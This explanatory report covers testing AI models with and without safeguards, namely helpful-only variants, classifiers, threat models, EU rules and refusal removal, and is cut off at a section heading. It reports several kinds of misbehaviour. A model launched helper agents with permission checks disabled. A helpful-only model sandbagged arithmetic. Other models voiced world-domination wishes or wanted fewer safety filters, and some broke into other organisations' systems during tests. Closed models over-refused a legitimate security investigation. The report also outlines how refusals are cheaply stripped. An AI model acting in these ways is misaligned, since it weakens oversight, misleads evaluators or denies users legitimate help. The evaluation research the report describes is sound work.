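# Testing AI models with and without their safeguards: helpful-only variants and production configurations

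## Helpful-only models, safeguards and production configurations

Before an AI company releases a large language model, testers try to find out whether the model could help someone do serious harm, such as breaking into a company's network or making a biological weapon. The version released to the public is trained to decline dangerous requests and is further protected by filters, monitoring and account rules, but testers often use a version without some or all of these safeguards. Different versions can answer the same question very differently, so a test result is hard to interpret without knowing which version produced it.

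A model's response to a harmful request depends on its configuration. Asked for ransomware, a program that encrypts a victim's files until the victim pays, a helpful-only model will write it as well as it can, because its developer has trained it to comply with every request, including harmful ones. A model with refusal training but no filters around it should refuse in its own words. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, has filters as well. In the consumer app, a filter detects the subject, the app passes the request to an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user sees a notice about the switch. Through the API, the interface that other software uses to reach the model, the same request by default returns only a block and a category for the refusal. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, the safety document that accompanied the release, describes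 both the app and API behaviours.

### From raw model to product

Training starts with pretraining. The developer has a neural network predict text from a very large collection of documents and adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to improve the predictions. The resulting model contains a great deal of knowledge but is a poor assistant.

Post-training turns the pretrained network into a usable model. Developers show the network examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning) and reward the kinds of answer that human raters prefer (reinforcement learning from human feedback). Refusal training uses the same methods to teach the model to decline harmful requests. It therefore changes the weights too, and the resulting refusals come from the model itself.

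Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, point out that developers may train for helpfulness and refusal together, rather than for helpfulness first and refusal afterwards. A helpful model without refusals may then never exist during training, and the developer has to make one for the tests. The raw pretrained network is a poor substitute. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, warn that models without post-training are harder to use and generally do not show the full extent of what is possible.

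The other safeguards don't change the model's weights. A classifier is a separate model that checks inputs, outputs or actions and blocks or flags the dangerous ones. According to Anthropic, Fable 5's hacking filter has two stages. A probe, which is a detector that reads the model's internal activity, screens all traffic. It passes anything suspicious to a second language model, which uses the probe's result in deciding whether to block the conversation.

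Monitoring and account controls supplement the current classifiers and are older than them. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card* (2024) described a system in which a flagged prompt triggered an extra instruction to the model to answer more cautiously, severe cases led to a block, and repeat offenders could lose their accounts. A developer can also write safety rules into the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before a conversation begins.

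Safeguards are all the measures meant to prevent users from getting harmful help, from refusal training to bans. Ahmad and colleagues distinguish the AI model, which is the trained core, from the AI system, which combines the model with data inputs, software and interfaces. Refusal training belongs to the model, while nearly all the other safeguards listed belong to the system.

### Four configurations

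Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have the same weights. Anthropic lifted the relevant safeguards on Mythos 5 and in June 2026 offered it only to a small group of vetted partners. Comparing the two models makes it easier to see how refusal training and outer filters work together.

| | Outer filters on | Outer filters off |
|---|---|---|
| **Refusal training present** | Production configuration, such as Fable 5 in the public app | Classifiers-off configuration, such as Mythos 5 in Anthropic's hacking tests |
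| **Refusal training absent** | Helpful-only model behind filters; no settled name | Helpful-only model, such as the one in Anthropic's expert biology tests |

A tester could use the combination at the bottom left to see what the filters catch without refusals. The other three combinations matter more in practice.

Switching off a classifier does not change the model's weights, so Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5's hacking skill also measure what Fable 5 could do without its filters. Helpful-only training produces a different model, so applying its test results to the release version requires assuming that the two have similar abilities. For its expert biology tests, Anthropic mostly used a helpful-only version from an earlier point in training. It expected that version's risk-relevant abilities to be broadly similar to those of the finished Mythos 5, but did not compare the two directly. The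 assumption is reasonable, but a test of the final model with its classifiers off does not need it.

A model without any safeguards added at deployment can still refuse most harmful requests. Anthropic tested the twin models Mythos 5 and Fable 5 with harmful single-message requests in seven languages, across 16 areas of its usage policy. Mythos 5, without those safeguards, responded harmlessly 97.09% of the time, and Fable 5, with its classifiers running, did so 96.94% of the time. The margins of error are about 0.2 points each, so the harmless responses came from refusal training, and the classifiers made no measurable difference. One likely reason the classifiers had so little effect is that Fable 5's new ones cover only a few subjects (hacking, biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model through its outputs, and frontier AI development), while the 16 policy areas are much broader.

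Hacking tasks gave the opposite result. The ExploitBench benchmark tests whether a model can turn known flaws in V8, the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, into working attacks. Anthropic found that Mythos 5, with the filters off, gained full control of the program on more than half of the 41 flaws. Its refusal training evidently did not stop it, which is not so surprising, since security researchers do this kind of work for defence. Fable 5's classifiers flagged 407 of 410 runs, but only after 27 turns on average, so the model may have already done part of the work before a flag. An evaluator who assumed that one layer covered every kind of harm would have been wrong on one of these two tests.

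In the June 2026 document, Anthropic describes the biology version as having "harmlessness safeguards removed" and the hacking set-up as Mythos 5 "with safeguards off". The phrases sound interchangeable but refer to different models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the successors, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, is even less precise. It describes the helpful-only version as lacking any safeguards, and Mythos 5.1 as having "no safeguards" in one passage and "more permissive safeguards" in another. Yet Anthropic also reports that Mythos 5.1 refused malicious coding requests at rates comparable to other recent Claude models, so it clearly still had its refusal training. Readers of a press report that shortens either description to "safeguards removed" can't tell which set-up the testers used. They would need to know whether the developer changed the weights.

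### Production is plural

A production configuration is the model together with the safeguards, tools and system prompt that a given group of users gets. Different groups get different configurations, so one model can have several.

The app and the API differ in their system prompts as well as in what happens after a classifier fires. The app comes with Anthropic's prompt, while a programmer on the API may supply none. On the 16-area test above, Fable 5's rate of harmless responses rose from 96.94% to 98.51% with a near-final version of the app's prompt. In longer conversations about child safety, the share that Anthropic judged appropriate was 88% without the prompt and 96% with it, though the margins of error there are several points wide. A company that builds its own product on the API gets that improvement only if it writes comparable instructions, as Anthropic encourages.

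Vetted users get looser safeguards, and the changes depend on the programme. In September 2026 Anthropic was relaxing the biology safeguards on Mythos 5.1 for members of its Life Sciences Verification Program, and planned to relax the hacking safeguards "in the near future" for members of a separate cyber programme. Every customer on Anthropic's enterprise plan can also use the less restricted model indirectly through Claude Security, a product that runs on Mythos 5.1, scans the customer's code for weaknesses and suggests repairs.

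A developer's own staff also use its models. Anthropic's employees used Mythos 5 extensively before its release, and the company monitors internal use, with another Claude model reviewing the records afterwards. Anthropic acknowledges that it is much less able to monitor what its models do at outside organisations. Internal use can therefore combine fewer blocks with closer monitoring, and testing the public app reveals little about it.

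Ordinary customers mostly notice the filters when they get in the way. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the commentator thezvi complained that a "sometimes comically" broad range of biology questions sent users down to Opus 4.8. He also noted that using Fable at all meant accepting 30 days of data retention.

That switch to a weaker model also affects measurement. The classifiers fired across every hacking evaluation that Anthropic tried, so Fable 5's scores on these tasks were nearly identical to Opus 4.8's, and Anthropic did not publish separate ones. Someone who ran a hacking benchmark through the public app would mostly be measuring the fallback model.

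Anthropic updates classifiers and system prompts on a different schedule from its models, and it describes its Fable 5 results as a snapshot from early June 2026. It had to revise the document reporting them two days after the date on the cover because it had changed how one of the new safeguards behaved. Fable 5.1 then launched with different restrictions. It lets every user search source code for vulnerabilities but still blocks the same search in compiled programs, where the person searching is more likely to be an attacker.

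Even tests run shortly before launch may not fully reflect production. Ahmad and colleagues note that a pre-release system with both model-level and system-level safeguards may still lack the policy enforcement, detection and response that operate once the system has real users. A claim about "production" should include the user group, the interface and the date.

### What a test can ask

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do at its best. For example, Anthropic had Mythos 5, with its filters off, attack a version of Firefox's JavaScript engine that had known flaws. The model produced a full working attack in 221 of 250 attempts. Good capability evaluations depend on elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools and sometimes extra training that bring out the model's full ability.

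A safeguard evaluation measures how hard it is to get harmful help from the protected system. An input that succeeds is called a jailbreak. Anthropic built an automated attacker that tried to get its models to complete short hacking tasks. It succeeded on 5% of the tasks with Fable 5, compared with 57% with Opus 4.8 under that model's own default safeguards.

Propensity is what a model tends to do without being asked, as distinct from what it can do. While monitoring its staff's use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found very rare cases in which the model launched helper agents with their permission checks disabled.

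A model's ability to cause harm can differ from its propensity to misbehave. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, published in 2026 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, gives the example of a model that obediently helps a malicious user. Such a model is dangerous even though it does exactly what the user asks. Another model may break rules while trying to help but have little ability to hurt anyone.

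The configuration tested can determine whether an evaluation measures a model's capability or the effect of its training. In a July 2026 test, Anthropic ran an evaluation of harmful influence campaigns on two versions of Claude Opus 5. The helpful-only version stayed well below the capability needed to run such a campaign on its own. The fully trained version refused the tasks, so its result alone would have shown the effect of its training but not whether it could have done the work.

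### Older labels

Reports from 2024 and 2025 use other names for these versions that are no longer in use. Anthropic ran its weapons-related tests for the Claude 3 and 3.5 models on a version it called "low-refusal". Bowen and colleagues complained that the term had no precise definition, so readers could not tell how often the model still refused.

OpenAI called safeguards "mitigations". In the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), it rated that model "before mitigations" as borderline medium risk for persuasion and low risk in its other three categories. This wording matched the company's rule at the time, which was not to deploy a model rated above a high-risk threshold until mitigations had brought the rating down to medium. In its system card for o1, from late 2024, OpenAI compared "pre-mitigation" and "post-mitigation" versions in detail, which Bowen and colleagues praised as a precedent for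 the industry. Meta described some of its hacking tests as run "without guardrails", although the models kept refusing.

The term "pre-mitigation" suggests an earlier stage of training, but joint training for helpfulness and refusal may never produce such a stage. Bowen and colleagues kept the term because it was common, but observed that developers may have to build a "helpful-only model" instead. By 2026, "helpful-only" was the standard label in Anthropic's system cards. The label describes what the developer intended, and a model can still refuse some requests after the training. In biology tests of Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic saw the helpful-only version of each occasionally refuse or underperform on a small fraction of tasks.

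## Why testers are given models without safeguards, and when both tests are needed

Planning a test starts with writing down a claim that the test could prove wrong. A developer might claim that its model can't give a beginner much help with making a dangerous virus. If the public app refuses every question about viruses, its refusals don't test the claim, because the app might refuse whether or not the model could answer them. Only a model that tries to answer could prove the claim wrong, so the developer needs to test a helpful-only model. If the claim is instead that the public can't get such help through the app, the developer needs to test the app itself with its filters running, because a helpful-only model could answer every question without refuting that claim.

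A testable safety claim specifies a person, the access that person has, the harm and a date. "The model is safe" specifies none of these. A testable version is "As of 1 October, a new API customer can't get working ransomware from the model in a week of trying." Testers would check this claim by spending a week trying to get ransomware through the API, configured as it is for a new customer.

The table below does this for seven threat models, which describe who might cause harm and with what access. Agents here are AI models that carry out long tasks with software tools.

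| Source of the threat | Safeguards that still apply | Configuration to test |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary API user, who simply asks | Refusal training, filters, monitoring, account rules | Production configuration of the API |
| Determined jailbreaker | The same safeguards, under attack | Production configuration, attacked by skilled testers, plus a helpful-only model to learn what a successful attack would yield |
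| Customer with fine-tuning access | Checks on the training data and any outer filters; refusal training may not survive | The model after fine-tuning through the customer's interface, with a helpful-only model as the worst case |
| Thief of the weights | Refusal training, until the thief removes it | Helpful-only model, with the tools a thief could add |
| Insider | Access controls and internal monitoring | Internal configuration for staff who use the model; helpful-only model for staff who could copy the weights |
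| Developer's own agents | Refusal training, permissions, internal monitoring | Internal configuration, with the agents' real tools and permissions |
| Downloader of open weights | Refusal training, until someone removes it | Helpful-only model, and the released weights after a serious attempt to strip them |

Fine-tuning access lets customers train a model further on examples they choose. Bowen and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI cite several studies in which customers with this access got past the developer's checks and restored unsafe behaviour. They add that in early 2025 Google let customers fine-tune Gemini 1.5 Flash and Pro with no restrictions on the training data. A tester who used only the ordinary chat interface would have measured refusals that those customers could easily train away.

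A helpful-only model is usually the wrong choice for testing the developer's own agents. The concern with these agents is propensity, meaning what the model tends to do unasked, and training a model to comply with everything may change that.

### The case for testing without safeguards

A model can score low on a dangerous task because it can't do the task or because it refuses to, as Anthropic's influence-campaign test of Claude Opus 5 illustrated. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), the European Union's voluntary rules for AI developers, lists refusals alongside software bugs as faults that engineers should find and fix, because both can make a model look less capable than it is.

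Testers can sometimes get around refusals by asking in a milder form. Bowen and colleagues had no helpful-only models, so they estimated chemistry knowledge with multiple-choice questions that released models almost never refused. This works for testing factual knowledge, but it is harder to do for a long practical task, such as planning a break-in, where the purpose is part of the task. How much ability refusals hide also varies by subject, so testers have to count the refusals before deciding how much they matter. Refusals did not stop Mythos 5, for example, from writing working attacks on Chrome's JavaScript engine.

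Safeguards can also fail after release. Attackers keep finding new jailbreaks while the model's weights stay the same, so testing the helpful-only model shows in advance how much damage a future jailbreak could do. If that model can do little harm, a jailbreak found six months later would mainly hurt the developer's reputation, but if it can do a lot, the developer needs a plan for cutting off access quickly. Developers who sign the Code agree to consider how likely their safeguards are to become less effective.

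Finally, a stolen or downloaded copy of a model works without classifiers and account checks, because those run on the developer's servers. Refusal training changes the weights themselves, so a copy keeps it, but it is easy to remove. *Guardrails Under Test*, an article published in 2026 by West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, cites work that cut the refusal rate of a 70-billion-parameter open model to about 1% for less than $200.

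These are good reasons to run a helpful-only test on any model that might be dangerous, but the result only estimates what an attacker could do. An attacker with more time or better tools might get further than the testers did, while one who removes the safeguards clumsily might damage the model and achieve less.

### The case for testing the production configuration

Users interact only with the production configuration, and the safeguards can fail only there. Testing a helpful-only model can't reveal a gap in refusal training, because its developer has trained the refusals out.

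Some of those gaps are large. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) asked released models to argue for harmful positions on subjects such as radicalisation. OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models almost never complied, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly every request, without a jailbreak. Helpful-only versions of all three would presumably have complied, so testing only those versions would have missed the difference.

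*Guardrails Under Test* describes a pilot study by Tech Against Terrorism, a London nonprofit that works against terrorist use of the internet. Its researchers graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models to single harmful requests, without follow-ups or jailbreaks. The models refused outright 57% of the time. In another 15% of responses, they warned about the danger but then gave the content anyway, which a careless grader could easily count as a refusal.

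The stated reason for a request also made a big difference. For the same technical content, models complied with 17% of requests when the user declared a harmful purpose and 42% when the user claimed to be a researcher. Two of the 27 models had their safeguards removed and complied with 89% and 100% of requests. If the averages include these two models, they could account for about seven points of each figure, but not for the difference between the figures.

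Refusal rates also varied by topic. Models refused about 80% of requests about explosives but complied with roughly two-thirds of those about operational security, planning by agents and autonomous operations. A developer who tested only explosives would have greatly overestimated how well the safeguards worked overall.

A production test can only find the failures its testers provoke, and nobody can try every jailbreak. Bowen and colleagues therefore treat its result as a lower bound on the harm an attacker could do.

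### Whether one test can be enough

A developer doesn't always need both tests to make a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to operate in a given setting. The developer can argue either that the model is unable to cause the harm even without safeguards (an inability argument) or that the safeguards reliably prevent the harm. On this view, testing can stop as soon as either argument succeeds.

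Bowen and colleagues discuss this view as an objection to their own proposal. They note that developers were already working this way. Anthropic mainly argued that its models lacked certain dangerous abilities, while Google emphasised that its models refused more often. They reply that evaluations should inform a developer's strategy as well as its safety case. Refusal tests on a model that lacks dangerous abilities show whether its safeguards are likely to work on more capable successors. Capability tests on a well-protected model help the developer prepare for worst-case scenarios.

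This reply is a weak argument about release. Anyone who makes it more or less concedes that one test can justify releasing today's model, and is arguing instead about what the developer should do next. The reply also depends on refusal results carrying over from one model to its successor, which they may not, because the successor has had new training and may have different filters, as Fable 5.1 did after Fable 5. A developer may not build strong filters for a subject until a model is capable enough to need them. The developer can also prepare for the worst without measuring it, by assuming that the model is dangerous and safeguarding it accordingly.

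A better reason to run both tests on a capable model is that any argument that its safeguards are adequate depends on a claim about what the model can do. No safeguard stops every attack. Anthropic's automated attacker still succeeded on 5% of short hacking tasks with Fable 5, and whether that rate is acceptable depends on what the attacker gains each time. It hardly matters if the attacker gets a script that any hobbyist could write, but it is far too high if the attacker gets a working attack on a hospital network. Testers need a capability test to find out which of these the model can produce.

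A helpful-only test can be enough without a test of the safeguards. If a thorough helpful-only test shows that a model can't help anyone make a nerve agent, the developer can release it without knowing how often its filters would have caught requests for that help. Relying on this test alone is risky because the testers may not have brought out everything the model can do. A model that falls just short of a capability threshold in March might cross it in May with better prompts or tools, and the developer would then need safeguards it had never tested.

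So the choice depends mainly on the helpful-only result:

- If the model falls far short of the threshold, a light check of the safeguards will do.
- If it comes close or crosses, the developer needs both tests, and the safeguard test should be toughest where the release depends on it.
- If the weights will be public, the safeguard test can't justify the release, however well it goes.

The Code similarly requires signatories to test their safeguards more broadly and deeply the more their judgement of the risk depends on those safeguards. They can skip outside evaluation for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with one already assessed. To qualify, the new model must raise no materially different risk scenario, score no higher on relevant benchmarks apart from minor and harmless gains, and have no known design difference that would materially increase the risk.

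### What the second test costs

A second test takes time and money. The developer may have to build a helpful-only model specially for it, and must then guard a model that complies with any request. Bowen and colleagues acknowledge that building such models outside the usual training process adds security risk. They propose robust security and restricted access, but don't estimate what these measures would cost or how much risk would remain.

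Having a helpful-only model stolen is probably only modestly more dangerous than having the safeguarded version stolen. Someone able to steal and run a frontier model could probably also remove its refusals, so stealing the helpful-only version would mostly save them some work.

Staff and outside testers, by contrast, need no technical skill to misuse a helpful-only model once they can chat with it. The Code accounts for this risk by letting signatories give fewer outside evaluators access to the least protected version and impose stricter security on them.

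Time is the other constraint. Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 business days suitable for designing, debugging, running and analysing tests for most risks and methods. A team that splits 20 days evenly between two configurations has 10 for each. Some tests are cheap enough to run on both. Adam Hadley, who runs Tech Against Terrorism, put the cost of its automated benchmark at $500. Tests that need biologists or professional hackers are much harder to repeat.

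A developer can sometimes avoid building a separate helpful-only model. If a short trial shows that refusal training rarely blocks the tasks, testers can switch off the classifiers and use the release model, as Anthropic did in its hacking tests.

### Open weights

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it privately, so the developer can't filter its output, ban its users or recall it, and refusal training is the only safeguard left. Tech Against Terrorism's full study, which CBS News covered in October 2026 in *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*, shows that this training gives little protection.

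The researchers sent 627 requests to 134 models, according to The National. ENTER.CO's *IA y terrorismo* describes these as just over 200 requests in three versions: one declared terrorist intent, one presented the request as a covert operation, and one claimed to come from a safety researcher. A model failed if it gave one complete, specific answer on a mass-casualty subject, or if it scored below 90 out of 100 on a scale that rewards consistent refusal. Eighty-one models failed, another 51 gave some useful advice, and only two provisionally passed.

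The test failed all 13 "abliterated" models, which are open-weight models altered to remove their ability to refuse. A single bad answer was enough to fail, and these models had no refusals left to prevent one, so comparing scores before and after the alteration is more informative. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B scored 97, and an altered version scored about 3.

The benchmark measures whether a model provides what the user asked for, not whether anyone could act on the answer. Llama 3.1 8B is a small model from 2024, and its altered version may well give bad advice. The fall from 97 to 3 therefore shows that the refusals could be removed, but a capability test is needed to determine how dangerous the altered model is.

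Developers have little time to react once a model's weights are released. ENTER.CO reports that altered copies of new models now appear in less than three days on average, down from more than 24 in 2024. In late September 2026, Hugging Face, the largest public store of AI models, hosted more than 29,000 repositories that advertised uncensored models, though an advertisement doesn't prove that the alteration worked.

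Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face told CBS News that the benchmark was a welcome signal, but that people shouldn't equate "abliterated" with "harmful". Refusals can also block legitimate work. When Hugging Face investigated an attack on its own servers, advanced closed models misclassified the investigation as an attack and refused to help, so the company used Chinese open-weight models. Tech Against Terrorism's recommendations include keeping stripped models out of public repositories, and Jernite called some of the recommendations incompatible with open research. His objection is about how to handle altered models, and doesn't change how easily refusal training can be removed.

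For an open release, the developer should base its decision on tests of a helpful-only model. It should also try to remove the safeguards from the weights it plans to release, as Tech Against Terrorism recommends, and publish how hard that was. Test results for the two models may differ because altering a model can reduce its performance, as *Guardrails Under Test* notes.

Moonshot AI offered Kimi K3 as a hosted service from 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. Government institutes in the UK and the US jointly tested only the hosted version. It reached step 17 of a 32-step cyberattack on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American systems. Its safeguards didn't stop it from trying to develop exploits, so its hacking result may be close to what a copy without safeguards could achieve. Testing the hosted version would reveal much less about the model's abilities in subjects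 it refuses, which may include some weapons questions.

### Use inside the developer

AI company staff and their agents often use a model before the public does, sometimes with fewer safeguards. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports a warning about this from Alan Chan and Sam Manning of the think tank GovAI. At a briefing on 29 September, Chan said that models inside AI companies had not necessarily gone through much safety testing and that "internal safeguards have not been deployed". He added that the evaluations companies publish before a release may not represent where the models have been used.

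Chan didn't point to a specific case. Most of the public evidence comes from tests that went wrong. OpenAI and Anthropic have both acknowledged that safeguards were off when their models broke into other organisations' systems during evaluations. Developers deliberately switch safeguards off in capability tests, so these incidents are weak evidence about everyday use by staff.

If a research agent has access to the company's code and runs without the public product's filters, the developer has to test that configuration before staff start using it, which may be weeks or months before the public release. A capability test with live tools is also a form of internal use, so the developer needs to test its monitoring and its isolation from the internet too.

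### Who asks for which configuration

Bowen and colleagues found support for their proposal in the second draft of the EU Code, which would have required developers to compare each model's risk "both with and without safety and security mitigations" in a report to regulators. The final text, from July 2025, is less direct. It requires developers to compare the risk with mitigations in place to the risk "with the model fully elicited".

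Full elicitation means bringing out everything the model can do, using methods at least as good as a likely attacker's. Done properly, this should include overcoming refusals, and the Code names fine-tuning as one way to elicit abilities. But the final wording no longer explicitly requires comparison with an unprotected model, and a developer could try hard to elicit the abilities of a model that still had its refusal training.

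Other provisions partly close this gap. Evaluation teams should get access to the version with the fewest safeguards, "such as a helpful-only model version, if it exists", so it's unclear whether a developer without one has to build it. Outside evaluators should get the same access, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe or the developer can't find a suitable evaluator after an early search, for example through a public call open for 20 business days.

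The Code comes closest to requiring both tests in its post-release commitments. Signatories agree to give independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to its counterpart with the fewest safeguards, again with an exception for similarly safe models.

According to the European Commission, the Code's safety chapter applies only to the few companies that provide the most advanced models. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code as voluntary. Companies can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act in other ways. The Commission's enforcement powers, which include requesting access to models, start on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

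In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the federal standards agency NIST, gets models through voluntary agreements with developers. NIST states that developers "frequently provide" CAISI with models whose safeguards they have reduced or removed, so that it can assess national security risks thoroughly. CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026 (Burg, 2026, *Google, Microsoft, xAI Will Allow Government to Vet New AI Models*), by which time it had completed more than 40 evaluations. OpenAI and Anthropic already had agreements (The Decoder, *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*). "Reduced or removed" covers both a model with its classifiers off and a fully helpful-only one, so it is unclear from NIST's statement how often CAISI gets the latter.

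Outside evaluators also ask for different depths of access. With black-box access, they can only send requests and read answers. Grey-box access adds some internal information, and white-box access includes access to the weights. An access request should specify both the depth of access and the model's configuration, because a tester can have black-box access to a helpful-only model or white-box access to one that still refuses requests. Bowen and colleagues want governments to receive the versions without safeguards, under strict security and confidentiality rules, so that officials can check developers' claims themselves.

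### Company practice in 2025 and 2026

When Bowen and colleagues surveyed published safety reports in early 2025, they found that companies rarely tested both versions.

| Developer and models | Tests without safeguards | Tests with safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o1 | Yes, in detail | Yes, in detail |
| Anthropic, Claude 3 and 3.5 | Yes, on a "low-refusal" version | None reported |
| Google, Gemini 1.5 | None reported | Yes, but without specific refusal rates |
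| Meta, Llama 3.1 | Unclear which version Meta tested for weapons risks | Unclear |
| Alibaba, Qwen-2 | None reported | A brief check of refusals |
| DeepSeek, V3 | None reported | None reported |

Even OpenAI was inconsistent. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025), a later summary of the work, noted that OpenAI had not yet published comparable detail for o3, the model behind its Deep Research product. Outside evaluators mostly tested models with their safeguards on. METR, a nonprofit that measures how well AI models work on their own, and the UK's AI Safety Institute both did this, and the survey suggests it may have been because they couldn't get versions without them.

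By 2026 some of these gaps had narrowed. Anthropic's report on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 covers a helpful-only model, a model with its classifiers off and the product with its safeguards on, whereas for Claude 3 and 3.5 the survey had found only tests of the "low-refusal" version. CAISI's access to models with their safeguards removed is a clear change from the government testing the survey described. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) uses the Code's rules on outside evaluators to assess eight developers, three of them Chinese.

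Progress is harder to find for open-weight models, even though the version without safeguards matters most for them. *Guardrails Under Test* reports that no major laboratory publishing open weights has said publicly whether its newest large models can resist having their refusals removed.

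## Making a helpful-only model and checking that it is fit for testing

Making a model helpful-only changes other behavior besides its refusals. Depending on the method, the model may still refuse requests on some subjects, or it may do badly on purpose when a prompt gives it a reason to. Either fault can make a dangerous model seem less capable than it is, so testers need to check a helpful-only model before relying on its scores.

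### Ways of removing refusals

The simplest way to make a helpful-only model is to leave out the training that teaches it to refuse. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI did this for GPT-4o. The company filtered safety-related questions and refusals out of the post-training data, then rewarded the model for answering every query. It also trained a version of o3-mini, a small reasoning model, without safety data. That version still refused on some subjects, although it was often easier to jailbreak on them than the original.

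Such residual refusals can appear even in a model that was never trained to refuse. In *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning*, Khursheed, Sosis and Roger (2026) took raw pretrained models and trained them to follow instructions, using only transcripts about maths. The models learned to follow instructions on other subjects too, but some often refused harmful requests. They probably learned to refuse from pretraining text, which now includes many conversations in which an AI assistant declines to help.

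Leaving out safety training also means that the developer has to post-train the model a second time. Training the finished model a little further on examples of compliance with harmful requests takes less work. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report describes one of the company's helpful-only models as a lightly fine-tuned variant of a production model, and Anthropic expects evidence about the production model's abilities to hold for the variant as well.

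The drawback is that the model may learn more than compliance from the examples. In one experiment, researchers trained GPT-4o to write insecure code, and the model then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. Broadly harmful behaviour that appears after training on a narrow set of bad examples is called emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues later traced it to patterns in the model's internal activity that correspond to characters from the pretraining text, including a "toxic persona". Training on bad examples strengthens such a character, and the model also takes on the character's other behaviour. Training on examples of an assistant helping with crimes could plausibly have the same effect.

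The choice of training examples seems to matter a lot. Khursheed and colleagues trained one Qwen model on harmful answers that three different models had written to identical prompts, and how misaligned it became depended on which model had written them. A reader who had spent a week on similar experiments commented on their post that plainly worded answers caused much less misalignment than obedient or enthusiastic ones. These results are informal and unreviewed, but a developer could easily check them.

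Developers can also edit a model's weights to suppress refusal, without training it on harmful examples. *Measuring Safety Alignment Effects in Autonomous Security Agents* (2026) explains that a small number of directions in an open-weight chat model's internal activity can sometimes control whether it refuses. The makers of abliterated models weaken this mechanism. The informal evidence on side effects is mixed. The same reader found that abliteration left a model's other propensities largely intact and some refusals in place. Another reader reported that an abliterated model repeated popular falsehoods more readily, although a probe of its internal activity could still identify the true answer.

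A model can also stop refusing without starting to answer properly. Qwen models are trained not to discuss subjects that the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. In figures that Khursheed and colleagues posted, the ordinary Qwen3.5 either refused such questions or gave the party's line 93.5% of the time, with refusals accounting for 21 percentage points. The abliterated version never refused, but it gave the party's line 96.5% of the time. A tester who only counted refusals would have missed that the altered model was no more informative than the original.

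The most elaborate method is to train a model to take on a whole character for whom helping with any request is normal. Khursheed and colleagues tried this after finding faults in models that others had made.

### What five helpful-only models got wrong

The study, which came out of the MATS research programme and Anthropic's Fellows Program, covered five models. Three were Anthropic's helpful-only versions of Claude Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The other two were Jinx-32B, a helpful-only version of the open-weight Qwen3-32B, and the abliterated Qwen3.5.

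| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a standard benchmark | Most models complied with almost all; Sonnet 4.5 often refused, and Opus 4.5 did so to a lesser extent |
| Open-ended questions that reveal emergent misalignment | Jinx often gave egregious answers; Sonnet 4 and the abliterated Qwen showed some misalignment |
| Asking the model about a harmful answer it has just given | Jinx and Sonnet 4.5 often expressed regret |
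| A user who describes a delusion | All but Sonnet 4.5 were among the models that tended to support it |
| A system prompt that tells the model to refuse harmful requests | The models still helped with them, although they could follow other system prompts |
| Simple arithmetic, with a reason to do badly | Opus 4.5 underperformed much more often than its ordinary version; the others did so about as often as theirs, or less |

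The misaligned answers varied widely in seriousness. Jinx's answers suggested crimes to users, expressed a wish for world domination and occasionally cited non-existent instructions to ignore human laws. Sonnet 4's misaligned answers were much rarer and usually expressed a wish for fewer safety filters so that it could help users better. Statements like that are fairly harmless in themselves when they come from a chat model, but they would matter more in a highly capable model running tasks with real tools.

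The expressions of regret suggest that the training had changed little beyond the models' first response. A benchmark of single requests would not reveal this, but an expert who questions the model for an afternoon might well notice it, because a model that expresses regret about its previous answer may not give a useful next one.

Sandbagging, or doing badly on a test on purpose, is the most serious fault in the table for a capability evaluation. In the Opus 4.5 experiment, the researchers gave the model a goal in its system prompt and then let it find information suggesting that a high arithmetic score would interfere with that goal. Ordinary Opus 4.5 often recognised the set-up as a test and rejected it. The helpful-only version reasoned explicitly that the goal came before accuracy, and gave wrong answers. This was probably largely because helpful-only training had taught it to go along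 with whatever the prompt asks for. The experiment doesn't show that the model would underperform in a biology test whose prompt gave it no such goal.

Developers haven't published how they made these five models, so the researchers couldn't explain why the models differed so much. They therefore made their own by training Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen models on examples of compliance with harmful prompts, along with maths problems to preserve general ability. The resulting models had many of the same faults: regret, agreement with users' delusions, and poor response to system prompts. Misalignment generally increased as training went on, so a developer who takes the obvious step of training further to remove remaining refusals may also make the model more misaligned.

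To check whether any extra training would have disturbed the models, the researchers repeated the supervised training with the same amount of harmless data in place of the harmful examples. Compliance with harmful requests stayed low and no egregious misalignment appeared, which is good evidence that the content of the examples caused the misalignment. The control didn't cover the reinforcement learning that followed, so it doesn't show how much that stage contributed.

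Starting from a raw pretrained network didn't help either, because training one to comply with harmful requests often produced more misalignment than starting from a model that already had its safety training. Compliance did carry over between languages, as models trained only on English examples also complied with most harmful requests in Chinese.

### Training a character

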